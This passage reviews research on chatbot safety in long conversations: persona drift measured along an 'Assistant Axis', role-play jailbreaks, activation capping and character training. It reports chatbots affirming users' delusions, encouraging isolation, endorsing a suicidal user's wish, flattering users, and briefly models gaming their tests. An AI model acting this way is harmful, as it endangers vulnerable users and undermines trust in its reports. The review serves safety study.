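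To find out why, Mock and colleagues read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. When a chatbot missed a risk in its reasoning, 66 percent of the replies failed. When it noticed the risk but didn't plan every step the criteria required, 58 percent failed, compared with 14 percent when it planned them all. In a few cases, the chatbot noticed the danger and decided to leave out a step, nearly always because the teenager had already turned down help. Developers might well have trained the Assistant persona to be considerate in this way.

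Automated labels for reasoning are approximate, and the written reasoning may leave out part of what led to the reply. The judge matched the clinicians' majority view 91 percent of the time, but most of those cases concerned whether a criterion applied at all, and only 58 tested whether the judge and clinicians graded a reply the same way.

### Models that held steady

Not every model got worse. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an average of 1.02, barely above the minimum of 1. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest. Only two of Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations contained a reply bad enough to use in the rewriting experiments. Newer versions of a model usually did better than older ones, except for Grok.

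Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users and scored the individual exchanges, so the researchers reran its test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which they still count as the lowest of the nine. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is uncertain, though, because GPT-5's score of 3.02 came from the first audit, which used a different user and judge. The researchers also found that judges graded replies from their own exact model more leniently.

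*Lost in Delusion* also found large differences between models. It used matched conversations in which simulated users grew more distressed, with and without delusions. When delusions were present, fewer than 5 percent of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with them to any degree, compared with 41 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53 and 61 percent for three smaller open models. The choice of model predicted failure better than any other factor in the experiment.

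Haiku 4.5's results depended heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues' search found a failure in the model 97 percent of the time, even though it refused the client in 86 percent of cases. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues counted dismissing or invalidating a client as harm. Haiku was more dismissive than GPT-5.5 in *Lost in Delusion*, so the firmness that helped it there may have lowered its score in Lee and colleagues' test.

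A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent can also help the user. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a test of how chatbots respond to developing delusions, one model refused early on to take the name the user gave it and said it was an AI. It kept offering help as the delusion grew, and in the 12th exchange it told the user to call emergency services immediately. In another scenario, about a harmful group disguised as a retreat, every model did badly, and one gave clear instructions, apparently without recognising the purpose.

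*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models on a scripted 30-day conversation. Every model received the same user messages, but the models followed four different courses. A longer and darker conversation therefore doesn't push every model in the same direction, and the differences must come from how developers built and trained the models.

The studies broadly agree that a safe first reply is little evidence that later ones will be safe, and that failures are more likely when the user pushes or escalates. But the three models Salmani and Lewis tested kept getting worse on average, whereas some of Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations recovered. This could be because Salmani and Lewis used small models that people can run themselves, or because their simulated user never stopped pursuing the original request.

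### From dozens of replies to months of use

A conversation of 10 or 20 replies is not short by ordinary standards, since half of those in Moore and colleagues' logs of delusional users were shorter. But the longest in the logs had roughly 2,500 replies, about 50 times as many as the longest simulated conversation. Adam Raine's lawyers say that he, a teenager, exchanged 300 messages with a chatbot in one day, which would be almost three times the length of the longest simulated conversation.

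Extending the curves past the end of the test would be guesswork. Between the sixth and the 51st reply, Gemma's share of safe replies to the medical request fell by about half a percentage point per reply. At that pace it would reach zero around the 80th reply. The test stopped too early to show whether the curve flattens out or every reply eventually becomes unsafe.

The best evidence on longer histories is still the *DelusionEval* test on real logs, where about 175 extra replies raised the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm by 11 points. The models Salmani and Lewis tested lost an average of 47 points in five more replies. The comparison is rough because the models, requests and judges all differ, but it suggests that a user's insistence weakens safeguards more than a conversation's length does.

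Over months of use, people also start new chats after a bad night or a fight with a parent, sometimes with a newer model or one that remembers the earlier chats. A simulated user doesn't lose sleep or drift away from friends, and it expresses dependence because it was instructed to. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that their 20 replies do not capture long-term use.

Most of these researchers also tested the models through developer APIs or on their own machines, without the classifiers, routing and age checks that surround a consumer product. ChatGPT could therefore do better than its underlying model did in these tests. But its memory of past conversations could also make it do worse, by carrying a user's delusion into a new chat.

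## Measurements of persona drift inside models

Someone reading a transcript has to judge from how a chatbot sounds whether it has left its usual character. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead record its activations while it writes and compare them with those it produces as the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues published the main study of this kind in January 2026, and ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, later accepted it. They studied where the Assistant sits among the characters a model can play and which conversations move the model away from it.

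### Building the Assistant Axis

The study covers Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers drew up 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. They wrote five instructions for each role and asked each model 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. The questions allowed answers to vary by role, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, on which a diplomat and a cynic would disagree. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from each model in its normal mode.

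A small OpenAI model then sorted the answers by whether the model being studied had fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or refused. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a layer halfway through the network over the text of the answers. The resulting role vector is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as the role's position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

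Next they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The model's normal answers lay almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two outermost roles. In the other directions, they were well inside the range.

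The Assistant Axis itself comes from a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activation in normal mode − average activation across the fully played roles

The researchers project a reply's activations onto this direction to get a single number, which is higher when the model is closer to its Assistant persona. The number does not measure how replies differ along other directions.

Personas vary along more than one dimension. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70 percent of the variation among roles. In replies from a large set of real chats, all the persona components together accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the replies.

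### Pushing models along the axis

Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues had to show that this one affects behaviour. They did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the axis to the model's activations while it runs.

One test used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which a model normally plays while still calling itself an AI. When the researchers asked Qwen, playing an economist, where it came from, it named Alibaba. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered São Paulo. All three models took on other identities more often when steered this way, although Gemma's tended to be nonhuman. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style like that of the Claude conversations.

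The other test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. They got harmful answers between 65 and 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 percent for the same questions without a jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the harmful answers substantially, while steering away increased them slightly.

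These results are good evidence that the axis is related to safe behaviour in these models. But some of the printed replies show that a model can return to the Assistant's manner and still give a bad answer. Qwen, told to play a human trafficker, switched to bland recruitment advice after steering, but still mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable. Gemma, told to play an activist who promotes self-harm as protest, encouraged suicide before steering. After steering, it recommended professional help but also wrote that drastic measures are sometimes necessary.

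Lu and colleagues also steered base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, and let them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models described more supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. The opposition between the Assistant and spiritual characters therefore seems to come largely from the pretraining text.

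### Four kinds of conversation

In the drift experiment, a frontier model played the user. Lu and colleagues wrote five characters for each of four domains and had another model invent 20 topics per character, for a total of 100 conversations per domain. Each conversation ran for up to 15 replies. They repeated the whole set with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the simulated user, to guard against quirks in any one model, and a person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

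| Domain | Example of a simulated user | Movement away from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A student working on a physics simulation | Slight |
| Writing | A magazine editor trimming a feature before a deadline | Slight in general, with some drift in Gemma |
| Therapy-like talk | A graduate student who freezes at minor feedback from an adviser | Clear in all three models |
| Philosophy of AI | A media artist speculating about ideas that only an AI could grasp | Clear in all three models, and in Llama larger than in the other domains |

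This is the best evidence that emotional vulnerability and themes such as machine consciousness move models in the same direction. The pattern held for every combination of model and simulated user. The distressed students in the therapy domain were far from a suicidal crisis, so a conversation may not have to be extreme to move a model.

Lu and colleagues found that therapy and philosophy conversations both moved models down the axis, but this is weaker evidence that thematic drift and the failures that endanger vulnerable users are the same problem. The simulated users in the philosophy conversations raised the theme themselves, so the conversations did not have to drift towards it. And because the axis gives only one number, two kinds of conversation could both move down it and still be far apart in directions it does not measure. It would have been more surprising if both had moved models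 to the same region of the whole persona space, but they reported only positions along the axis.

The instructions to the simulated user matter too. Lu and colleagues told it that it was role-playing "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. It received the same instruction in the coding conversations, where the model drifted little, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference between domains. But a user who is looking for strange behaviour can find it much more easily when discussing consciousness than when discussing Python. Ordinary people who discuss their feelings with a chatbot might cause less drift than the simulated user did.

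### The latest message or the length of the conversation

The averages for therapy and philosophy mostly fall as the conversation continues, which looks like gradual erosion. To find out why, Lu and colleagues used an embedding of each user message, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to predict the position of the next reply. The message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one.

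They concluded that the latest message has the most effect on how close a model stays to the Assistant. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept models near it. Models moved away when users pressed them to reflect on their nature, asked for a particular literary voice, or confided something painful, such as how their hands shook through a pottery class.

If this is right, length may matter only because people tend to confide more as a conversation goes on. A user who opened with the most painful message might get a similar reply to one who reached it after an hour. This would also explain why some conversations were already lower on the axis at the first reply. When Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the main principal component instead of the axis, they found that therapy and philosophy conversations often fell over time or started low.

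The two R² figures don't prove this, though. How far a reply moves depends on both the current message and the previous one, so a prediction that uses only the current message was always likely to do badly. The high figure may also come largely from differences between domains, since almost any measure can distinguish a message about Python from one about grief. The simulated user also wrote each message in response to what the model had said, so the earlier conversation affects the reply's position through the user's messages.

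A cleaner test would send the same message early and late in a conversation and compare the model's activations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did something close to this, with a different direction, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. Then they replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness and, after each exchange, checked where answers to the same yes-or-no questions fell along that direction. One question was "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). After a few exchanges, the answers that had been on the "true" side had moved to the "false" side, and vice versa.

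The questions stayed the same, so the earlier conversation must have caused the change. Answers to basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. Replacing the earlier conversation with a science-fiction story, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the earlier text presents the model as a participant who says such things.

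*ContextEcho* tests the effect of length more directly, although it measures models' replies rather than their activations. The researchers stopped real coding sessions at several points and asked the model an unrelated personal question, such as its favourite programming language. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely each reply kept to an assistant's cautious register. For 17 of the 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points more than the filler did.

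The drop often appeared at the earliest point the researchers measured and did not keep growing as the session went on. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, and so did the real session in shuffled order. A large amount of a certain kind of text may be enough to cause the drop, and neither the length of the conversation nor its particular history seems to be responsible.

These results are compatible with the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while *ContextEcho* interrupted the coding to ask about preferences, which is close to the kind of self-reflective question that moved models in the drift experiment. A model could stay near the Assistant while coding and still drift when asked about its preferences in the same session. The drifted replies in *ContextEcho* were also mostly harmless, such as a model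 saying that it prefers Python, which is out of character for a cautious assistant.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to do harm after it has moved away from the Assistant. They asked the model to play one of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, and recorded its position on the axis. Then they asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 combinations of role and opening question with 440 harmful questions, so every model gave more than a million responses to harmful questions.

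The further a model was from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a correlation (r) of 0.39 to 0.52. If the relationship is linear, this distance accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers. The rest depends on other factors, including the role the model is playing. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

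Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while those far from it gave many or few depending on the character. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that a model that leaves the Assistant persona can take on harmful traits but doesn't have to. This supports the idea that keeping a model near its Assistant persona would remove a source of harm, at least for this kind of request.

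Vulnerable users seldom make this kind of request, however. A question about ransomware is plainly dangerous and the model has to refuse it, whereas the failures in the Raine and Habib complaints include missed hints, excessive sympathy and a conversation that should have ended. Nobody in this experiment was in distress, so we can't assume that the low rate of harm near the Assistant end extends to those failures. TherapyProbe's validation spirals, in which a chatbot keeps offering sympathy as a patient grows more hopeless, might register as normal Assistant behaviour.

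Lu and colleagues did look at such failures in a few individual conversations, in which a person or a frontier model played the user.

In one of these, the user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen. The model hedged at first, but its position on the axis fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," and then called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. Lu and colleagues describe the replies as sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs. The conversation therefore contains both sycophancy and persona drift, and the measurement can't show which came first.

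Another simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as a uniquely understanding companion. When the user decided never to talk to anyone again, Qwen promised to stay with them forever and did not suggest contacting other people. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide.

The most serious conversation was with Llama. The user became attached to the model, which answered cautiously at first but later claimed to have a special relationship with them. Near the end, the user wrote that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea instead of treating the message as an emergency.

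In all of these conversations, the position fell as the replies got worse. That fits the view that persona drift causes harm, but the users' messages also became more extreme, and the regression suggests that those messages largely determine the position. The messages could therefore have caused both the low position and the harmful replies, without either causing the other. The researchers also set out to produce concerning replies, so these conversations show that the pattern can occur but not how often it does.

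The best evidence that the position itself matters is that the replies improved when Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with activation capping, which stops the position from falling below a set value.

A fourth case went in the opposite direction. The opening message told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, and the model immediately moved far from the Assistant. It moved back as the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. The models that Salmani and Lewis tested did not recover when the simulated user's messages grew milder. The difference may be that Qwen's user actually changed the subject, while Salmani and Lewis's users kept pursuing the same request.

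### Replications and criticisms

Another team has reproduced the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure on Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Steering also worked again. Across nine languages, a jailbreak that tells the model to play an unscrupulous character got clear harmful help 51 percent of the time. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 23 percent, and steering away from it raised it to 58 percent.

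Yoo and colleagues then built a separate axis for each of 31 languages, and these differed much more. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, and it was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Measurement noise doesn't seem to explain the low Swahili figure, because two separate attempts at the Swahili axis agreed at 0.886. Chinese was an exception among the well-represented languages, at 0.62, even though Qwen's developer is Chinese.

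The model's normal answers in the less common languages were further from the Assistant end of the English axis before any conversation had begun. This could mean that a Swahili speaker starts with a less stable Assistant, or that the English axis measures Swahili poorly. The study by Yoo and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because it relied on machine translation that no person checked and didn't measure drift over a conversation. Either way, a developer who monitored drift with an English axis might misjudge users who write in other languages.

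In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many small components that often match recognisable ideas. They gave a small Gemma model thousands of messages in which users expressed emotions, and compared its activity as the Assistant, as an assigned character such as a teacher or a dog, and as the writer of a story. They checked their main findings on a small Llama model.

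Danilov and colleagues found a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, which normally separates role-play and storytelling from the Assistant's more detached manner. Strong emotion from a user sometimes switched it on without any request for role-play, and the Assistant's behaviour became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered the state at once, while Llama moved into it over several turns, which is some evidence that drift can be gradual in one model but not in another. They regard the state as related to drift along the Assistant Axis. This supports the link between emotional users and persona drift, although the models are much smaller than those behind consumer chatbots.

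Their other main finding was that the assigned characters kept a core of the Assistant's features and added an immersive state and their own traits. If drift works the same way, a drifted model is still partly the Assistant, and training that strengthens the core might not remove what has been added to it.

Some criticism concerns what the axis measures. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applies a similar analysis to different personas, such as Refusal, Frustrated and Emoji. The main component seemed to reflect how much a persona constrains the model's behaviour, rather than how closely it resembles the Assistant. The main direction among personas therefore depends partly on which personas the researchers choose. Lu and colleagues had noticed a related problem in Llama 3.1 70B, where the main component did not clearly pick out the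 Assistant. They therefore recommend the subtraction, which includes the Assistant by definition.

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis from answers to single questions and then used it to measure replies deep into a conversation. If the meaning of a direction can change within a few exchanges, as the findings of Lampinen and colleagues suggest, a lower score at the 15th reply may not mean what it would have meant at the first. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They did not test the Assistant Axis, so it may be more stable than the direction they studied. The conversations that Lu and colleagues describe as drifted do read that way, which suggests that the axis kept at least some of its meaning.

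Sycophancy may need its own measurement, because a model can flatter a user in the Assistant's ordinary voice. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Lu and colleagues build on, found a separate direction for it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) adapts the role-vector method to detect sycophancy and deception by comparing personas that show these traits with personas that don't. A monitor meant to protect vulnerable users might therefore need to track several directions at once.

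### Reasoning and frontier models

Lu and colleagues tested all three models without reasoning. Qwen 3 32B can work through a problem before answering, but they switched that mode off. Reasoning could change the results, since OpenAI has said that its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) tracks eight problem-solving personas, such as an explorer, through the written reasoning of several models. In the middle of a response, the explorer was essentially absent from an ordinary model but present in three reasoning models. If a model's persona changes several times before it answers, a drift measurement averaged over everything it wrote could hide drift in the final reply or suggest drift that the user would never notice. The study can't show whether reasoning keeps a model closer to the Assistant persona, because that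 isn't one of the eight.

The evidence on frontier models is behavioural. *ContextEcho* tested several and found that neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how much it would drift. No published study seems to have repeated the four-domain experiment with activations from a frontier model, partly because only the developers can access them. OpenAI, for example, could replay Adam Raine's conversations through GPT-4o and check whether the model's position fell before the replies that his parents' lawyers quote.

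## What happens when models are held or trained to their persona

Developers can try to keep a model in its Assistant persona by adjusting its activations while it writes, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by training the weights so that the model is less likely to leave the persona. Lu and colleagues tried adjusting activations in a few conversations with simulated vulnerable users. Most of the training research had other aims and used short conversations.

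### Activation capping

Activation capping sets a minimum for a model's position on the Assistant Axis. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the software checks the position and raises it if it is too low. Lu and colleagues write the operation like this:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − t, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and t is the minimum. The product h·v is the projection, the model's position along the axis.

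Suppose the minimum t is 5 and the projection h·v is 2. Then h·v − t is −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, h·v − t is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. In both cases, the components of the activations perpendicular to the axis don't change. Ordinary steering would add 3v both times, moving the projections to 5 and 10.

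The name is a little misleading, because the method sets a minimum for the projection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which uses the method to stop models gaming their tests, calls such a minimum a "floor" and reserves "cap" for a maximum.

The example with a projection of 7 also shows that capping doesn't change a bad reply if the chatbot gives it while well inside the Assistant's range.

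If the minimum is too low, capping affects only extreme cases, but if it is too high, capping changes almost everything the model writes and may damage its abilities. To choose it, Lu and colleagues collected the projections of 912,000 answers from their earlier experiments, some in the model's normal voice and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the minimum. The 25th, which a quarter of the answers fall below, gave the best balance.

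They add that the Assistant's average projection lies at about the same point. This is puzzling, because the Assistant's normal answers should be near the top of the axis. It would make more sense if they had counted percentiles from the top. Either way, a minimum close to the Assistant's average would slightly raise the projection of perhaps half of the model's ordinary output, so capping would affect normal conversations as well as those that had gone wrong.

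Capping one layer had no useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

Lu and colleagues tested these settings on 1,100 harmful questions, each paired with a role-play jailbreak like those in their steering test. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent. The models' scores held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

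The 60 percent is a relative reduction. Before capping, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, so roughly 26 to 35 percent would still work afterward. Lu and colleagues also chose the setting that scored best on these tests from among many, so it might do slightly worse on new cases. The benchmarks don't cover fiction or role-play, where users are most likely to notice that the model can't move far from its usual character.

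The 60 percent figure comes from tests that each asked a single harmful question after an instruction to play a harmful character, not from long chats with vulnerable users.

### Replayed conversations

The evidence on vulnerable users comes from three conversations in which Lu and colleagues had seen the models drift. They reran each one with capping on and every user message unchanged.

- Qwen had told a user with growing beliefs about AI sentience that they were a pioneer. With capping, it gave more measured answers about consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.
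- Qwen had promised to stay forever with a user who was cutting off other people. With capping, it still offered emotional support but gently suggested talking to others.
- Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

The user's messages were the same both times, so the better replies weren't a response to a milder user. This is good evidence that keeping a model close to its Assistant persona can improve how it responds to a distressed person, at least in these two models.

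The replays are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real conversation. A user who had received a gentle suggestion to call a friend might have argued, left, or calmed down, but in the replay they carried on as though the chatbot had encouraged them. Arguing could make things worse, since Mock and colleagues found that teenagers who pushed back got more unsafe replies. On the other hand, better early replies might have prevented some of the later messages, in which case the replays understate the benefit.

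Capping was active when the model wrote the late replies, but some of their improvement may have come from the model's own better replies earlier in the conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that replacing a single bad reply makes later ones slightly safer.

Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to someone at risk. They also used these conversations to confirm their choice of settings, so the three cases are not an independent test. They describe using capping in real products as an open challenge.

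### Reminders and steering against flattery

A developer can also influence the persona without changing the model's activations. *ContextEcho* tested inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens, perhaps 60 English words, between a long coding session and the next question. This brought replies closer to the Assistant's usual register in all 23 models. The insertion takes much less compute than retraining, but the test measured how the models sounded, not whether they would notice a suicidal user.

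Steering a model away from a bad persona may not be enough to improve its advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that steering a model against a sycophantic persona raised its rate of warranted pushback, meaning disagreement when the user needed it, only from 16 to 20 percent.

The researchers then built another direction from examples of constructive pushback. Steering along it raised warranted pushback to 39 percent, while unwarranted pushback rose from 1 to 5 percent. Making a model flatter less doesn't automatically teach it when and how to disagree. If the same holds in long conversations with deluded users, a model held to its persona would still lack much of what it needs to respond well.

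### Preventative steering

Preventative steering protects a model's character from the side effects of training. For example, training a chatbot further on customer conversations that happen to be full of flattery would normally change its weights until it flatters too.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced directions of this kind as "persona vectors", proposed adding the sycophancy direction to the model's activations during training. Because the added direction already makes the model flatter people, training changes the weights less. When the developer removes the direction afterwards, the model should flatter people less than if it had been trained without it.

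Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how preventative steering affects safety. They trained three small models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, scores for the trait rose from between 4 and 34 percent to between 89 and 100 percent. The strongest preventative steering reduced this increase but did not prevent it. Sycophancy scores ended at 28, 60 and 76 percent in the three models, and hallucination scores at between 70 and 95 percent.

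The researchers also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench:

| Model | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, steering | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

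The large improvements are in the hallucination columns, where the training data had apparently removed much of the models' tendency to refuse. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted that damage. Sycophancy is closer to the problem facing vulnerable users, but the results for it were small and mixed. Results on other benchmarks didn't always match those on HarmBench. The larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 percent on one of them and fell slightly on another. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

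Tang and colleagues did not report any tests on long conversations, and the method addresses drift caused by training, not drift within a conversation. Lu and colleagues mention preventative steering as a possible way to stabilise the Assistant but did not try it.

### Character training

Character training teaches a model a personality. Anthropic and OpenAI both do something similar but haven't published the full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a version that anyone can run and used it to give 11 characters to three small models. The characters included humorous, sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and misaligned ones.

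For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to use playful banter. A larger model answered prompts in character, and the small model answered the same prompts in its normal way. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the in-character answers.

Next, the small model wrote its own training data. It produced 10,000 texts about itself, such as a long biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained the model on all 12,000.

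The researchers tested how firmly the characters held by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. The trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given a character through a system prompt or steering.

Another test is more relevant to long chats. The original model, before any character training, answered a question in its usual assistant voice. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. A classifier that tried to identify the intended character from this second reply scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the model was trained without the self-written data, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84.

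A chatbot that has given bad replies would need this ability, but the models had to overcome only one earlier reply, which was harmless. Maiya and colleagues did not test longer conversations or distressed users.

The scores are also averages over all 11 characters, including the sycophantic and misaligned ones, so the training made characters stable whether they were good or bad. The loving character validates feelings and offers hopeful support, and a model that consistently did this could still get stuck in the validation spirals that Chandra and colleagues described. The "flourishing" character tells people hard truths and was less sycophantic. Developers therefore need to choose the right character before making it more stable.

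Warmth seems to be a particular risk. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reviews work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training a model to be warm made it more likely to agree with false claims in emotional conversations. In the paper's own experiments, models trained on the satisfaction of a mix of users could still tell users who were at fault from those who weren't, but became more likely to endorse everyone, including users who had explicitly asked for the opposite.

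Maiya and colleagues report that character training had little effect on general ability, except with the misaligned character. Another possible exception in their results is Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one. The other two models' scores changed much less. A drop in truthfulness would matter for a user with delusions, so this is worth checking in larger models.

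The self-written conversations carry another risk because they resemble the setup that led Claude Opus 4 into its spiritual bliss state. If warmth builds on itself in such exchanges, as the interview with Bowman and Fish suggested, a developer could inadvertently train the model on the themes it tends to drift towards. Developers who use this method would need to read a sample of the conversations before training on them.

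### Training for consistency over long conversations

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tested much longer conversations, of up to 60 turns, or about 30 replies from the trained model if a turn is one message. However, they trained simulated users rather than chatbots.

Simulated patients tend to recover too quickly. A model playing someone with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words, perhaps because post-training rewards cheerfulness. Abdulhai and colleagues scored each conversation by the share of the patient's lines that a judge model found consistent with the patient's description. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the judge's verdicts as the reward.

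The scores rose by 38 percent for patients, 21 percent for students and 59 percent for casual conversation partners, compared with the untrained model. They stayed high as conversations got longer.

These results show that training can keep a model in character over dozens of messages. A developer could apply the same method to a chatbot by rewarding replies that fit a description of the Assistant. But a chatbot that has been joking with a user should become serious if the user mentions suicide, and a simple consistency score might count that change as a mistake. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method could penalise justified changes of tone, and warn that "consistency alone is not a proxy for ethical or beneficial behavior".

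Their method may be more useful for testing chatbots than for training them. A simulated patient who recovers after one sympathetic reply makes a chatbot look safer than it is. A patient who stays depressed for 30 replies would better show how the chatbot handles a difficult conversation.

### Training on conversations with distressed people

Other researchers have trained models directly on the skills that these conversations require. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a model playing a therapist talked with simulated patients and received rewards for good therapy and safe replies. Human raters' scores for its skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20, which is still high for a therapist. The overall rate also doesn't show whether violations became more common as conversations went on.

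*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used reinforcement learning over many turns to train a model to conduct the first interview with a psychiatric patient. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which model had written them. In a separate set of 127 simulated interviews, training nearly doubled the model's score on a clinical checklist, to 0.706.

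The trained model still underestimated acute safety risks in 12.9 percent of cases designed to be difficult, and it left out at least one critical question in 60.6 percent of simulated interviews. An intake interview also has a clear purpose and end, unlike months of conversation with a chatbot.

Medical training doesn't necessarily help either. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a benchmark by Liu and colleagues that tested 27 models in 50,000 adversarial medical conversations. The median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0, and specialised medical training made models more vulnerable.

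The same paper proposes testing chatbots in 20-turn therapy conversations. The tests would check whether a chatbot changes its clinical position without good reason, keeps its assessment of risk stable and maintains a coherent tone. These measures are useful, but researchers would also need to check whether the chatbot's assessment was right, because a chatbot that missed the danger at the start and never revised its assessment could score well on stability.

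OpenAI's October 2025 retraining is still the closest public example of a developer training a model on crisis conversations and then testing it in long ones, but it was not persona training.

### Spiritual themes in later Claude models

Anthropic has continued to study what happens when copies of Claude talk to each other. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a section on open-ended self-interactions, which Anthropic placed in a chapter called "Impressions". *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of that section, describes 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. It gives the most common topic for five of the models:

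| Model | Most common topic | Approximate share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

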